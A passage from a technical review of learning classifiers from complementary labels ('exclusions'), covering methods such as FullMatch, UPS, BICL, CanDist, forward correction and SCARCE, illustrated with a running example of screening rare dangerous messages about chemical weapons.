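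On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the final classifier reached 57.7% accuracy with FixMatch alone and 58.7% when exclusions were added for every unlabelled image. Adding exclusions only for images without an ordinary pseudo-label gave 58.6%, while adding them only for images that had one gave 57.8%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from images that would not have been used with FixMatch alone.

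A rule based on rank alone can exclude a class to which the model gives a fairly high probability. For the message about the valve, chemical weapons ranks fourth with a probability of 14%. FullMatch would keep it in the candidate set with k at 4 but exclude it with k at 3. UPS would keep it because 14% is well above the 5% threshold.

### Uses in 2026

Some larger systems still use exclusions as a small component. *Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition based on Dynamic Threshold and Negative Learning* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts photographs of faces into seven expressions. When the system's confidence is too low to give a face an ordinary pseudo-label, it excludes the least likely expression and repeats this until every remaining expression has a probability above a set limit.

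Adding exclusions raised accuracy on one collection of faces from 61.6% to 62.2% with 100 labels, and from 83.6% to 83.8% with 4,000. Neither gain is clearly distinguishable from chance, because the full system's accuracy varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.4 points with 4,000. A change to how the network extracts facial features added another 2.4 points with 100 labels.

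Unlike CIFAR-10, this collection has classes of very different sizes, with 5,957 happy faces and 355 fearful ones. But Cai and colleagues used similar numbers of labelled examples for each expression and reported only overall accuracy for this collection, so their results do not show whether exclusions helped or hurt the recognition of fear. Fearful faces make up about 2% of the collection, which is still more than 200 times the dangerous class's share in the running example.

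Exclusions slightly lowered accuracy in one test of another recent system. In *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, Hong, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on one style of image and adapt it to another, using three labelled examples per class in the new style. The system excludes 16 of the 65 object classes, chosen at random from those other than its first guess. These exclusions lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 66.2% in adapting from artworks to clip art, but raised it from 81.4% to 81.9% and from 82.2% to 82.4% in two other tests.

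Hong and colleagues suggest that the system sometimes excluded the true class. The formula from Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. When the first guess is wrong, a random draw of 16 of the 64 other classes includes the true class a quarter of the time. That comes to about 8.4% of images in the clip-art test and less than 5% in each of the other two. Chance could also explain the differences in accuracy, which are small. Accuracy on clip art rose to 68.5% when Hong and colleagues also penalised the network for giving different predictions for two altered copies of the same image.

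### Errors that agreement cannot detect

FullMatch assumes that a model which gives consistent predictions for altered copies of an image is also accurate. Consistency is easy to measure without labels, but a model can be consistently wrong. In an extreme case, a model might rank cat first and dog second for every image. Its predictions for the two copies would always agree, so k would fall to its minimum of 2 and FullMatch would exclude the other eight classes. With ten equally common classes, this would exclude the true class for 80% of the images, and the agreement test would not detect the error.

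Chen and colleagues argue that computing k over all the unlabelled images reduces the risk of overfitting, since some are always too uncertain to get an ordinary pseudo-label. This helps if the difficult images produce unstable predictions, but not if the model makes the same mistake on both copies of an image.

Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Hong and colleagues found that a basic version of their classifier mistook many calendars for notebooks. If the model classifies both copies of a calendar as a notebook, their agreement confirms the mistake, and training on the result can make it worse. Hong and colleagues note that a model has difficulty correcting such errors by itself.

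A text classifier could miss a dangerous message in the same way. Suppose a user asks about a nerve agent in terms that sound like plumbing, and the developer makes two copies by changing a few words. If the model has never learned to tell such a request from a plumbing question, it may rank plumbing first and chemical weapons near the bottom for both copies. The more consistently it makes this mistake, the lower k becomes, and the more likely FullMatch is to exclude the dangerous class.

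The ten runs in UPS have a similar weakness, because they all use the same trained network with different units switched off. They can show that a prediction is unstable, but not that the network has learned the wrong thing. In the first round on CIFAR-10, UPS selected 3,734 pseudo-labels for automobiles and only 1,065 for cats, although the two classes are equally common. Rizve and colleagues corrected this by selecting equal numbers for every class in the early rounds, which raised final accuracy from 88.8% to 91.9%. Equal selection would backfire with a rare class. If a developer in the running example selected 1,000 messages for each topic, at least 900 of those labelled "chemical weapons" would be benign.

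Using two separate networks makes shared errors less likely. Xu and colleagues start two networks from different random weights and have each supply exclusions for the other. But both learn from the same labelled images, so they share any gaps in those images. In one version, the exclusions a network receives are more often classes it tends to confuse with its partner's guess. These exclusions are more informative than random ones but also riskier, because when the partner's guess is wrong, the true class is likely to be one of these easily confused classes.

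A developer can find errors that all the copies, runs or networks share only by comparing predictions with true labels. One method, conformal prediction, keeps a set of candidate classes for each input and uses labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be to include the true class at a chosen rate, such as 99%. The developer can then exclude every class outside the set. Moezzi (2023), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction*, proposes combining conformal prediction with UPS but does not test the combination. The chosen rate is guaranteed only if the model did not train on the examples used to set the sizes. Moezzi's algorithm reuses the training examples, which after the first round include the model's own pseudo-labels, so it loses much of this protection.

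Even a valid 99% guarantee covers only the average over all inputs, so it could still fail for all 100 dangerous messages in the running example. To protect the dangerous class, the developer would have to calibrate on dangerous messages alone. By the standard formula, a 90% guarantee requires at least 9 labelled dangerous messages that the model has not trained on, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by never excluding the dangerous class.

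## Collecting exclusions from people and AI annotators

Developers without a trained classifier can ask a person or a general-purpose AI model for exclusions directly. The wording of the question affects which classes the annotator rules out and which mistakes are likely.

### Ways to ask

One option is to draw a class at random for each input and ask, "Is this class k?" The annotator's preferences then have no influence on which class is chosen. Ye, Mai and colleagues (2024) trace the usual assumption that exclusions are evenly spread to this format in *libcll*, a software toolkit for learning from exclusions. With ten classes, about a tenth of the answers are "yes" and give ordinary labels. If the developer in the running example asked one such question about each of the million messages, the answers would yield about 900,000 exclusions but only about ten positive examples of the dangerous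 class. The format also suits a specialist who can judge only one class.

Ye and colleagues describe a variant that asks whether a set of classes contains the true one. A "no" rules out every class in the set, and a "yes" rules out every class outside it. Suppose the set for the message about the valve is car repair, plumbing, chemistry homework, chemical weapons and medicine. An annotator who could not choose among these five could still exclude the other five topics by answering "yes".

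Asking an annotator "Which of these four classes does not fit?" gives a single exclusion. The question is easy because the annotator only has to find one class that is clearly wrong. But annotators choose which class to exclude, so their answers are concentrated on the classes that are easiest to dismiss.

Asking annotators to list every class that might fit produces the most exclusions, because any class they leave out counts as ruled out. But an annotator who stops after the obvious answers excludes the other classes without considering them. According to *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), models that process both images and text tend to favour the most iconic object in a picture and leave out others. Wang, Xie and colleagues allow for this kind of error in *Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models as Noisy Partial Annotators*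 by assuming that a model's list may not contain the true class.

### The same question put to people and to a model

In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers each picture with four randomly drawn classes and asked them to choose any one that was wrong. Three workers labelled each picture, each with a fresh draw of options, and were paid three cents per ten pictures. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-20, which groups the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into twenty, and from two smaller collections with ten and twenty classes. Wang and colleagues had wanted to use all hundred classes, but in early tests existing methods could not learn a useful classifier from so many, even when every exclusion was correct.

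Between 2.80% and 5.19% of the workers' exclusions were false, depending on the collection. On CIFAR-10, 3.93% were false, compared with 10% for blind guessing, so the workers made about 61% fewer errors than chance. People who name the class of CIFAR-10 pictures make 80% fewer errors than chance. The workers' exclusions were therefore wrong less often than ordinary labels, but were a smaller improvement over guessing.

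The workers also excluded some classes more often than others. On CIFAR-10 they most often excluded "airplane" and "automobile". On one of the smaller collections they excluded "pizza" and "torch", which are easy to recognise, more often than "cardigan" and "alp". The choice also depended on the picture, since workers who saw a vehicle tended to exclude an animal.

Classifiers learned much less from these answers than from artificial exclusions that were evenly spread and always correct. With forward correction, a training method that uses the transition matrix, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.2% to 34.8% in one version and from 61.3% to 38.1% in another. When Wang and colleagues varied the properties of the labels separately, false exclusions reduced accuracy the most.

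A later project, ACLImage (2025), asked the same question of LLaVA, a model that answers written questions about images. Mai and colleagues report that only 0.24% of its exclusions on CIFAR-10 were false, about a sixteenth of the human rate. But its exclusions were spread less evenly across the classes. It excluded the most frequently chosen class about 3.3 times as often as the least, compared with 1.6 times for people. They attribute this to a preference for certain "safe" answers.

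In screening, "chemical weapons" would be the exclusion least likely to be wrong. Suppose an annotator in the running example excludes it whenever it is among the four options, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The overall error rate would be only 0.004%, but 40 of the 100 dangerous messages would have their true class wrongly excluded. A developer could prevent this by leaving the dangerous class out of the options and asking about it separately.

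### Bias-Induced Constrained Labeling

Mai and colleagues turned skew into an advantage in May 2026 with a method called Bias-Induced Constrained Labeling, or BICL. Instead of drawing new options for every picture, it gives similar pictures the same four options:

1. Use a network trained without labels to describe each picture as a list of numbers. Group similar pictures with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, into as many clusters as there are classes.
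2. Draw four classes at random for each cluster. These are the options for every picture in it, in an order that changes from picture to picture.
3. Ask LLaVA which of the four does not belong to the picture, and record its answer as a complementary label.
4. Label five pictures of each class by hand and use them to estimate the transition matrix. Then train a classifier with a method that uses the matrix.

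The fixed options make each exclusion more informative. If options are random, a label such as "not truck" could apply to a picture of almost any other class. Under BICL, it can come only from clusters that had "truck" as an option. With 100 classes, 100 clusters and four options per cluster, each class is an option in four clusters on average. If the clusters matched the classes perfectly, "not truck" would narrow the possible classes from 100 to about four.

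Real clusters mix classes, so the narrowing is weaker. Mai and colleagues measure the narrowing with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the true class that remains once the exclusion is known. A choice among n equally likely classes has an entropy of log₂ n bits. On CIFAR-100, a random correct exclusion leaves 99 equally likely classes, or 6.63 bits. BICL's exclusions leave 4.57 bits, equivalent to about 24 equally likely classes. On TinyImageNet-200, which has 200 classes, they leave 5.84 bits, equivalent to about 57.

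The table shows the test accuracy of classifiers trained on different labels. All rows except the last use forward correction.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exclusions, all correct | 65.0% | 20.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Exclusions by people (CLImage) | 39.3% | 19.8% | – | – |
| Exclusions by LLaVA (ACLImage) | 56.6% | 25.4% | – | – |
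| Exclusions by LLaVA with BICL | 81.2% | 50.8% | 46.7% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary labels by LLaVA | 85.1% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 16.5% |

The last row supports the idea that a model can be better at ruling classes out than at naming them. With ten classes, training on LLaVA's ordinary labels produced a better classifier than training on its exclusions, but with 20 or more classes, the exclusions worked better. The pictures were tiny, and LLaVA often replied that they were too blurry to label until Mai and colleagues told it to choose the most probable class. If a model could name the classes more reliably, its ordinary labels might work better even with 20 or more classes.

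LLaVA's choices among the four options contributed little to accuracy. In a test on CIFAR-20 that used the true classes in place of clusters, Mai and colleagues replaced LLaVA with a rule that picked one of four wrong classes at random. Accuracy was 69.8% with the rule and 68.9% with LLaVA. The gain thus comes mostly from giving different groups of pictures different options. LLaVA's role in the full method is to avoid the true class, and only 0.026% of its exclusions on CIFAR-100 were false, compared with 1% for blind guessing.

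The five hand-labelled pictures per class matter more than the headline gains suggest, and someone screening for a rare danger may not have even five. Mai and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on five labelled pictures per class, with random, correct exclusions for the rest. Using a smaller network than the one in the table, this classifier reached 44.5% on CIFAR-100 and 27.2% on TinyImageNet-200, while BICL reached 44.8% and 31.1% with the same smaller network. On CIFAR-100, then, adding a few ordinary labels to random exclusions raised accuracy almost as much as BICL did.

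### What the entropy argument proves

Mai and colleagues support their method with a lower bound on a classifier's error rate:

P(error) ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂(C − 1)

Here H is the entropy of the true class once the exclusion is known, I is the information, in bits, that the picture carries about its class, and C is the number of classes. Lower entropy lowers the bound, and they take this to explain why concentrated exclusions work better.

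The bound does not show that lower entropy reduces errors. It comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that gives the same formula with H as the entropy of the class before any exclusions. An exclusion cannot raise this entropy on average, so substituting the smaller value produces a weaker bound. The original bound still applies whatever exclusions the developer collects. The new bound can also fail to rule out any error rate. For example, if pictures in 100 equally common classes almost fully reveal their class, I is close to 6.64 bits, and the right-hand side is negative even for random exclusions.

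The experiments are better evidence. On each collection, BICL had the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy of the sets of exclusions that Mai and colleagues compared. Information and accuracy also fell together on CIFAR-100 when they asked LLaVA to answer with an option's number instead of its name. Each exclusion carried 1.06 bits about the true class instead of 2.07, and accuracy fell by about eight percentage points. The share of false exclusions fell too, from 0.026% to 0.014%, so errors cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

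In 10,000 random simulations for each of three list lengths, Mai and colleagues found that restricting the options lowered the entropy every time. But it does not always help, and they constructed a case in which it raised the entropy from 1.20 to 3.05 bits because nearly every class ended up with the same options.

### A class too rare to form a cluster

All four collections in these experiments are balanced, but in the running example only 100 of a million messages are dangerous. Ten clusters would hold 100,000 messages each on average. K-means places its cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance between items and their nearest centre, and 100 messages contribute very little to that total. Splitting a large benign topic would reduce the total more than giving the dangerous messages their own cluster.

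Suppose all 100 dangerous messages are in the same cluster as the 111,100 about chemistry homework, so both kinds get the same four options. The calculated chance that these options include neither chemistry homework nor chemical weapons is one in three. If they include neither, every possible answer is true of both kinds of message. Unless the annotator happens to favour different answers for them, the two classes then have identical rows in the transition matrix, and a classifier that learns from these exclusions through the matrix cannot tell them apart.

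If "chemical weapons" is one of the options, a good annotator can exclude it for the homework but not for the dangerous messages, and the classifier can learn from that difference. But this requires the annotator to recognise the dangerous messages.

More clusters might isolate the dangerous messages, but an average of 100 messages per cluster would require 10,000 clusters. Mai and colleagues tried up to four times as many clusters as classes. On CIFAR-100, going from 100 clusters to 150 reduced accuracy from 46.7% to 37.0%, though a 50% increase made little difference on the other three collections.

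Estimating the matrix is also difficult, because a developer would have to read about 50,000 random messages to find the five dangerous ones needed for the dangerous class's row. BICL therefore looks better suited to distinguishing benign topics from one another than to finding dangerous messages.

### Asking a language model for every possible class

In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the "list every class" question on text. Their method, CanDist, prompts a large language model for several possible labels, then trains a small classifier to identify the right one. They asked GPT-3.5 to label the texts in six datasets, giving each text either one class or every class that might apply. The table shows how often the true class was missing from the answer.

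| Collection | Classes | Missing when asked for one | Missing when asked for all | Average number listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 28.9% | 10.9% | 1.70 |
| Medical conditions | 5 | 37.7% | 11.0% | 1.95 |
| Banking requests | 77 | 33.9% | 19.9% | 2.00 |
| News topics | 4 | 11.3% | 2.8% | 1.70 |
| Parts of medical abstracts | 5 | 34.8% | 20.9% | 1.81 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.75 |

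GPT-3.5 listed two classes or fewer on average, even with 77 to choose from. Only about 0.3% of its exclusions for the banking requests were false, by calculation.

A milder prompt asked for one class, plus others only if the model was unsure. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 listed an average of 1.07 classes when classifying questions by type, and it left out the true class for 25.3% of them. It seldom listed more than one class, although its single answers were wrong for more than a quarter of the questions.

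Xia and colleagues also asked for a single class 40 times and pooled the answers. The pooled answers left out the true class for 15.7% of the questions, a worse result than asking once for all possible classes.

To train the small classifier, CanDist first gives each listed class equal weight, then adjusts the weights in proportion to the small classifier's own predictions. If the small classifier's top prediction is a class that the language model left out, CanDist sets the text aside because the language model probably omitted the correct class. If the small classifier becomes very confident in that prediction, CanDist overrides the exclusion and brings the text back with the predicted class as its label.

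The final classifier reached 87.8% accuracy on new TREC questions, compared with 82.3% for the best method that used only single labels and 77.2% for GPT-3.5 answering directly with a few examples. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On the banking requests, CanDist reached about 76%, compared with 74.6% for the best single-label method. The same small classifier trained on human labels reached 97.8% on TREC and 93.3% on the banking requests, so listing candidates recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the language model's errors.

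GPT-4o, a stronger annotator, gave better lists for TREC. The true class was missing from 3.7% of them, and they were also shorter, averaging 1.44 classes. The final classifier reached 96.4%, close to the result with human labels.

The training method could still cause the classifier to misclassify texts from a rare class. Suppose the language model lists chemistry homework and chemical weapons as possible classes for a request about a nerve agent. A small classifier that has seen 111,100 homework questions would probably favour homework. CanDist would then shift the weight to homework and discard chemical weapons, the correct class. The experiments cannot rule this out, because the largest training set had 11,550 texts, and a class with a base rate of 0.01% would appear in it about once.

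### Asking a language model for a wrong answer

The four-option question contains a "not", which caused trouble for the language models of 2023. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) gave seven models questions with two possible answers and asked them to pick either the right one or the wrong one, which are logically equivalent tasks. They used 500 questions from each of four collections about common sense and science, and showed the models ten worked examples first.

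On every collection, every model was better at picking the right answer than at picking the wrong one when asked for it. On one set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 scored 89.0% when asked for the right answer and 77.8% when asked for the wrong one. Letting it reason in writing raised these scores to 93.7% and 85.3%. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 scored 85.8% and 26.6%. Random guessing would score 50%, so this model usually gave the right answer when asked for the wrong one. The gap was smaller for larger models, and for the largest, Falcon 180B, it was only 1.2 points on these questions.

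The written reasoning shows how this happens. When asked what to call someone who isn't clever, one model wrote that "stupid" describes such a person, then gave "stupid" as the incorrect answer.

A developer who collected exclusions from such a model would find the true class among them far too often. When Balepur and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model five options and asked for a wrong one, it picked the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The 70-billion-parameter version did so only 5.8% of the time, but its errors accumulated, and after three eliminations the right answer remained for 78.8% of questions. Its final accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 81.4% when it chose directly from all five options.

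Developers who can see a model's scores can use them to rule out options without asking the model to name a wrong one. In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) had a 3-billion-parameter model score each option as a possible right answer, then removed the option with the lowest score. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the right answer remained 91.9% of the time, although the model's final choice was correct only 68.7% of the time.

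Newer models handle the negative question better, at least for pictures. LLaVA's false exclusion rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.23% with BICL, which would be impossible if it regularly misread the question. Mai and colleagues also collected exclusions from two more recent models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. Classifiers trained on these exclusions reached 81.0% and 78.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the 81.2% with LLaVA. Both models' exclusions gave slightly better results than LLaVA's on TinyImageNet-200 but clearly worse results on CIFAR-100, about 39% compared with 46.7%.

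*Tng-clip* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, still has limited ability to recognise that something is absent. Wording also affects accuracy, as asking LLaVA for an option's number instead of its name raised its false exclusions on CIFAR-10 from 0.23% to 0.64%. None of these tests involved dangerous text, so a developer would need to test the chosen model and wording on the messages to be screened.

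One such test needs no true labels. The developer gives the model two classes for each message and asks in separate conversations which one fits and which one does not. If the model names the same class both times, one of its answers must be wrong. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's two answers were consistent 81.3% of the time, while repeating the question of which one fits gave the same answer 97.3% of the time. The test works only if exactly one of the two classes is correct, and like other tests of agreement, it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

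## Loss functions that learn from exclusions

Developers train a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. For an ordinary label, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where log is the natural logarithm and p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the labelled class. Cross-entropy is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. An exclusion does not specify the true class, so training on it requires a different loss. Researchers have proposed several, based on different assumptions about how annotators choose which class to exclude.

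### The direct loss

The simplest loss for the label "not class k" is −log(1 − p_k), where p_k is the probability the classifier assigns to class k. The loss is zero when p_k is zero and grows as p_k approaches 1. Kim and colleagues used this loss for negative learning.

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each training step changes the scores in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the loss's gradient. Differentiating −log(1 − p_k) gives these changes, each multiplied by the size of the step:

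- The score of the excluded class k falls by p_k.
- The score of every other class j rises by p_k × p_j / (1 − p_k).

An exclusion therefore teaches the classifier very little unless the classifier gave the excluded class a high probability. In the running example, the model gave the message about the valve a 0.4% probability of being cookery and a 24% probability of being car repair. The label "not car repair" would lower the score for car repair 60 times as much as "not cookery" would lower the score for cookery.

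The score of each other class rises in proportion to the probability that class already has. After "not car repair", the score for plumbing rises by 0.069 and the score for chemical weapons by 0.044. If the message is about chemical weapons, this step raises the score of a wrong class more than that of the true one, and only further exclusions can correct the ranking.

At the start of training, each of the K classes has a probability of about 1/K, so one exclusion raises each remaining class's score by 1/(K(K − 1)). This is why Kim and colleagues needed many more exclusions per picture when the class list was long.

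The direct loss also works badly when annotators strongly favour some exclusions over others. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, tested it on handwritten digits. For each true digit, they split the nine wrong digits into three groups of three and drew 75% of the exclusions from one group, 24% from another and 1% from the last. Accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 94.3% when they drew exclusions evenly. The loss still worked well in a milder test with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%.

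The extreme case probably fails because training does little to separate the true digit from the three that annotators seldom exclude. Suppose the classifier assigns 90% probability to a wrong digit from the 1% group and 10% to the true digit. Annotators exclude that wrong digit in only 1 of 300 cases, so the average loss is just 0.008, compared with zero for a perfect prediction. The same mistake with a digit from the 75% group would give an average loss of 0.58.

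### An unbiased estimate of the ordinary loss

In *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019) showed how to estimate a classifier's risk, which is its average loss on ordinary labels, from exclusions alone. Their earlier method from 2017 could do this only for a few special losses, which did not include cross-entropy.

The derivation assumes that annotators choose evenly among the K − 1 wrong classes and make no mistakes. For a given input, let q_k be the probability that it belongs to class k and r_k the probability that its label is "not class k". Then:

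r_k = (1 − q_k) / (K − 1), and therefore q_k = 1 − (K − 1) r_k

Let ℓ_k be the loss if the true class is k. The expected ordinary loss is the sum of q_k ℓ_k over all classes. Substituting for q_k turns this into the sum of all the losses minus (K − 1) times the sum of r_k ℓ_k. The last sum is the average loss on the excluded class, so the developer can use this loss for each label "not class k":

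(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_K) − (K − 1) ℓ_k

A three-class example shows that it works. Suppose an input belongs to class A, and the classifier gives A 70%, B 20% and C 10%. The cross-entropy losses for A, B and C are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, which add up to 4.269. The annotator is equally likely to write "not B" or "not C":

- For "not B", the loss is 4.269 − 2 × 1.609 = 1.050.
- For "not C", the loss is 4.269 − 2 × 2.303 = −0.336.

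The average of the two is 0.357, exactly the loss for the ordinary label A.

The estimate is right on average, but the second result is already negative, which an ordinary loss can never be. A training set often contains only one exclusion per input. Suppose that exclusion is "not C", the true class is A, and the network gives A 1%, B almost 99% and C one in a million. The ordinary loss is 4.6, but the formula gives −9.2. The label "not B" would give 18.4 and restore the correct average, but it is not in the training set. A flexible network can therefore lower its training loss without limit by pushing p_C towards zero, whether or not it learns to tell A from B.

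Ishida and colleagues saw this overfitting in practice. When they trained a linear model on handwritten digits, the estimated risk fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Test accuracy peaked at about the same time and then declined. With a larger network, the estimate went negative sooner and accuracy fell much further.

One method limits the problem by splitting the estimate into one part for each true class. The part for class k estimates π_k times the average loss on inputs from that class, a quantity that cannot be negative. One version replaces any negative part with zero. Another, called gradient ascent, reverses the training step when a part becomes negative, which pushes that part back up. Gradient ascent worked better with deep networks.

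Even with this fix, an unbiased estimate does not guarantee a better classifier. Ye and colleagues compared the methods on correct, evenly spread exclusions, as the estimate assumes. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent reached 58.0% accuracy and the direct loss 65.5%. But on handwritten Japanese characters, gradient ascent did better, with 74.3% against 71.9% for the direct loss. Lin and Lin note that the gradients of the unbiased estimate have high variance, so individual training steps are unreliable.

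A developer without ordinary labels can also compute the unbiased estimate on held-back exclusions to choose between trained classifiers. Ishida and colleagues tried this with forward correction, which has its own selection measure. Using the unbiased estimate instead raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.4% on digits but lowered it from 77.5% to 73.5% on pictures of clothing.

### Forward correction

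Annotators rarely spread their exclusions evenly across classes. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that accounts for this, now usually called forward correction. It uses a transition matrix Q, in which Q_ik is the probability that an annotator excludes class k when the true class is i.

The network first produces its usual class probabilities p_i. An extra layer then multiplies them by the matrix to predict how likely each exclusion is:

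P("not class k") = Q_1k p_1 + Q_2k p_2 + … + Q_Kk p_K

The loss is −log of this value for the exclusion that the annotator gave. After training, the developer removes the extra layer and uses the class probabilities.

Suppose annotators label 30% of plumbing messages "not cookery" but only 5% of medical messages. That label is then evidence for plumbing over medicine, and forward correction uses it. Differentiating the loss shows that each step moves the network's probabilities towards those Bayes' rule would give after the exclusion. If the matrix is even, Bayes' rule removes the excluded class and rescales the rest. Forward correction then has the same gradient as the direct loss, and Lin and Lin prove that the two methods are equivalent. Using the direct loss therefore assumes an even matrix. In their extreme test on digits, forward correction with the true matrix reached 95.3%, compared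 with 27.5% for the direct loss.

Yu and colleagues tested how much a network's accuracy depends on knowing the matrix. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the same network reached 90.8% accuracy with ordinary labels.

| Wrong classes that annotators could exclude | Accuracy with the true matrix | Accuracy with an estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, evenly | 73.4% | 43.0% |
| All nine, unevenly | 78.8% | 70.6% |
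| Only three for each true class | 85.3% | 84.6% |

They estimated the matrix in three steps:

1. Train a network to predict which class the annotator will exclude from an input. This needs only exclusions.
2. Label 5 or 10 inputs from each class by hand, choosing ones whose class is beyond doubt.
3. Run the network on the hand-labelled inputs from class i and average its predictions. The result is row i of the matrix.

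The second step is necessary because exclusions alone do not show which class produced a pattern. A developer might find a group of messages that annotators mostly label "not cookery" and "not travel", but many topics could produce that pattern. The developer can identify the topic from a few messages whose class is known. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* describes collecting such clear-cut examples as often unrealistic.

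The estimate was worst for even exclusions because the network in the first step predicted them poorly. A developer who knows that exclusions are even can write the matrix directly, without estimating it.

Lin and Lin offer an explanation for the better results with concentrated exclusions. They study a variant that predicts how often annotators would exclude each class from an input, then chooses the class whose row of the matrix is closest to that prediction. They prove that the error rate is at most (4√2/γ)√R, where R measures the error in the predicted exclusion frequencies and γ is the smallest distance between any two rows (the sum of the absolute differences between their entries).

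For an even matrix, γ is 2/(K − 1), or 0.22 with ten classes and 0.02 with a hundred. γ reaches its maximum of 2 when no two classes share a possible exclusion. If two rows are identical, as could happen with BICL for chemistry homework and chemical weapons, γ is zero and the bound provides no guarantee.

Forward correction also assumes that the choice of exclusion depends only on the true class, but annotators look at the input too. An annotator might readily rule out the plumbing class for a chemistry question about titration but hesitate to do so for one about pressure in a pipe. The transition matrix has a single row for chemistry homework, which cannot represent both cases.

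### SCARCE

Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, introduced SCARCE, a method that needs neither evenly distributed exclusions nor a transition matrix. It treats each class as a separate yes/no problem. For class k, inputs labelled "not class k" are known negatives. All other inputs are unlabelled and include both members of class k and non-members that nobody has excluded from it.

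The method rests on what Wang and colleagues call the selected-completely-at-random assumption. For each class k, there must be a constant c_k such that:

P(label "not class k", given an input outside class k) = c_k

The constant can differ between classes, so annotators may exclude cookery more often than medicine. But for a given class it must be the same for every non-member, so that the known negatives are a random sample of the non-members.

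The network computes a score f_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let ℓ(f_k) be the loss for treating an input as a member of class k and ℓ(−f_k) the loss for treating it as a non-member. Let a_k be the share of all inputs with the label "not class k", and write N[…] and U[…] for averages over the known negatives and the unlabelled inputs. The risk for class k is:

R_k = (1 − π_k) N[ℓ(−f_k)] + (1 − a_k) U[ℓ(f_k)] − (1 − π_k − a_k) N[ℓ(f_k)]

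The first term is the loss on non-members, which the known negatives represent. The other two terms together give the loss on members. The second term covers all unlabelled inputs, and the third subtracts the part from unlabelled non-members, using known negatives as stand-ins. The total risk is the sum of R_k over all classes.

In the running example, 111,100 of the million messages are about plumbing and 888,900 are not. Suppose annotators label a random half of the 888,900 "not plumbing". This gives 444,450 known negatives and leaves 555,550 unlabelled messages, of which 444,450 are not about plumbing. The method subtracts the loss on the known negatives from the loss on the unlabelled messages. On average, this cancels the loss on the unlabelled messages that aren't about plumbing and leaves the loss on the 111,100 that are.

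The developer has to know the base rate π_k to set the weights. Wang and colleagues supplied the true base rates in their main experiments. In a separate test, small errors in the base rates did little harm, but large ones lowered accuracy. Existing methods can estimate π_k from the known negatives and the unlabelled inputs if some inputs outside the class don't resemble any inside it.

Because of the subtraction, the estimated loss on members can become negative, and Wang and colleagues found that overfitting often began at almost the same moment. They correct this by taking the absolute value of the last two terms:

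(1 − π_k) N[ℓ(−f_k)] + | (1 − a_k) U[ℓ(f_k)] − (1 − π_k − a_k) N[ℓ(f_k)] |

If the estimate falls below zero, its absolute value rises, so further training pushes it back towards zero. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average. Wang and colleagues prove that this bias disappears as the numbers of known negatives and unlabelled inputs grow, though a very rare class makes the subtraction harder to estimate.

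The tests of SCARCE used four collections of small images, each with ten classes, five methods of generating exclusions, and two networks per collection. SCARCE was the most accurate of the seven learning methods in 39 of the 40 cases, and gradient ascent did better in the other, CIFAR-10 with even exclusions. Two of the five methods of generating exclusions made them depend on the true class, which violates SCARCE's assumption. With one of these, SCARCE still reached 88.1% on handwritten digits with the simpler network, compared with 73.5% for the next best learning method. With even exclusions, it reached 91.3%. The comparison did not include forward correction.

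### Skipping the hard inputs

SCARCE's assumption fails when annotators exclude a class more often from easy inputs than from hard ones. The known negatives are then mostly easy, so they poorly represent the hard non-members among the unlabelled inputs. Wang and colleagues do not test this case separately, but its effect can be derived from their formula.

Suppose annotators find car repair hard to distinguish from plumbing, so they write "not plumbing" on only 10% of car-repair messages but on 90% of other non-plumbing messages. Car repair then makes up 1.6% of the known negatives but 56% of the unlabelled non-plumbing messages. The subtraction removes too little of the loss from car repair and too much from the easier topics. In effect, the formula adds 97,200 car-repair messages to the 111,100 genuine examples of plumbing.

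The absolute value limits the damage, because pushing the estimate below zero no longer reduces the loss. But the network can now wrongly make the estimate small by using the excess subtraction for easy topics to cancel its losses on real plumbing messages.

The dangerous class is more exposed to this error. If annotators ruling out chemical weapons skipped most chemistry homework, with the same 10% and 90% rates, the formula would in effect add about 97,400 homework messages to the 100 dangerous ones.

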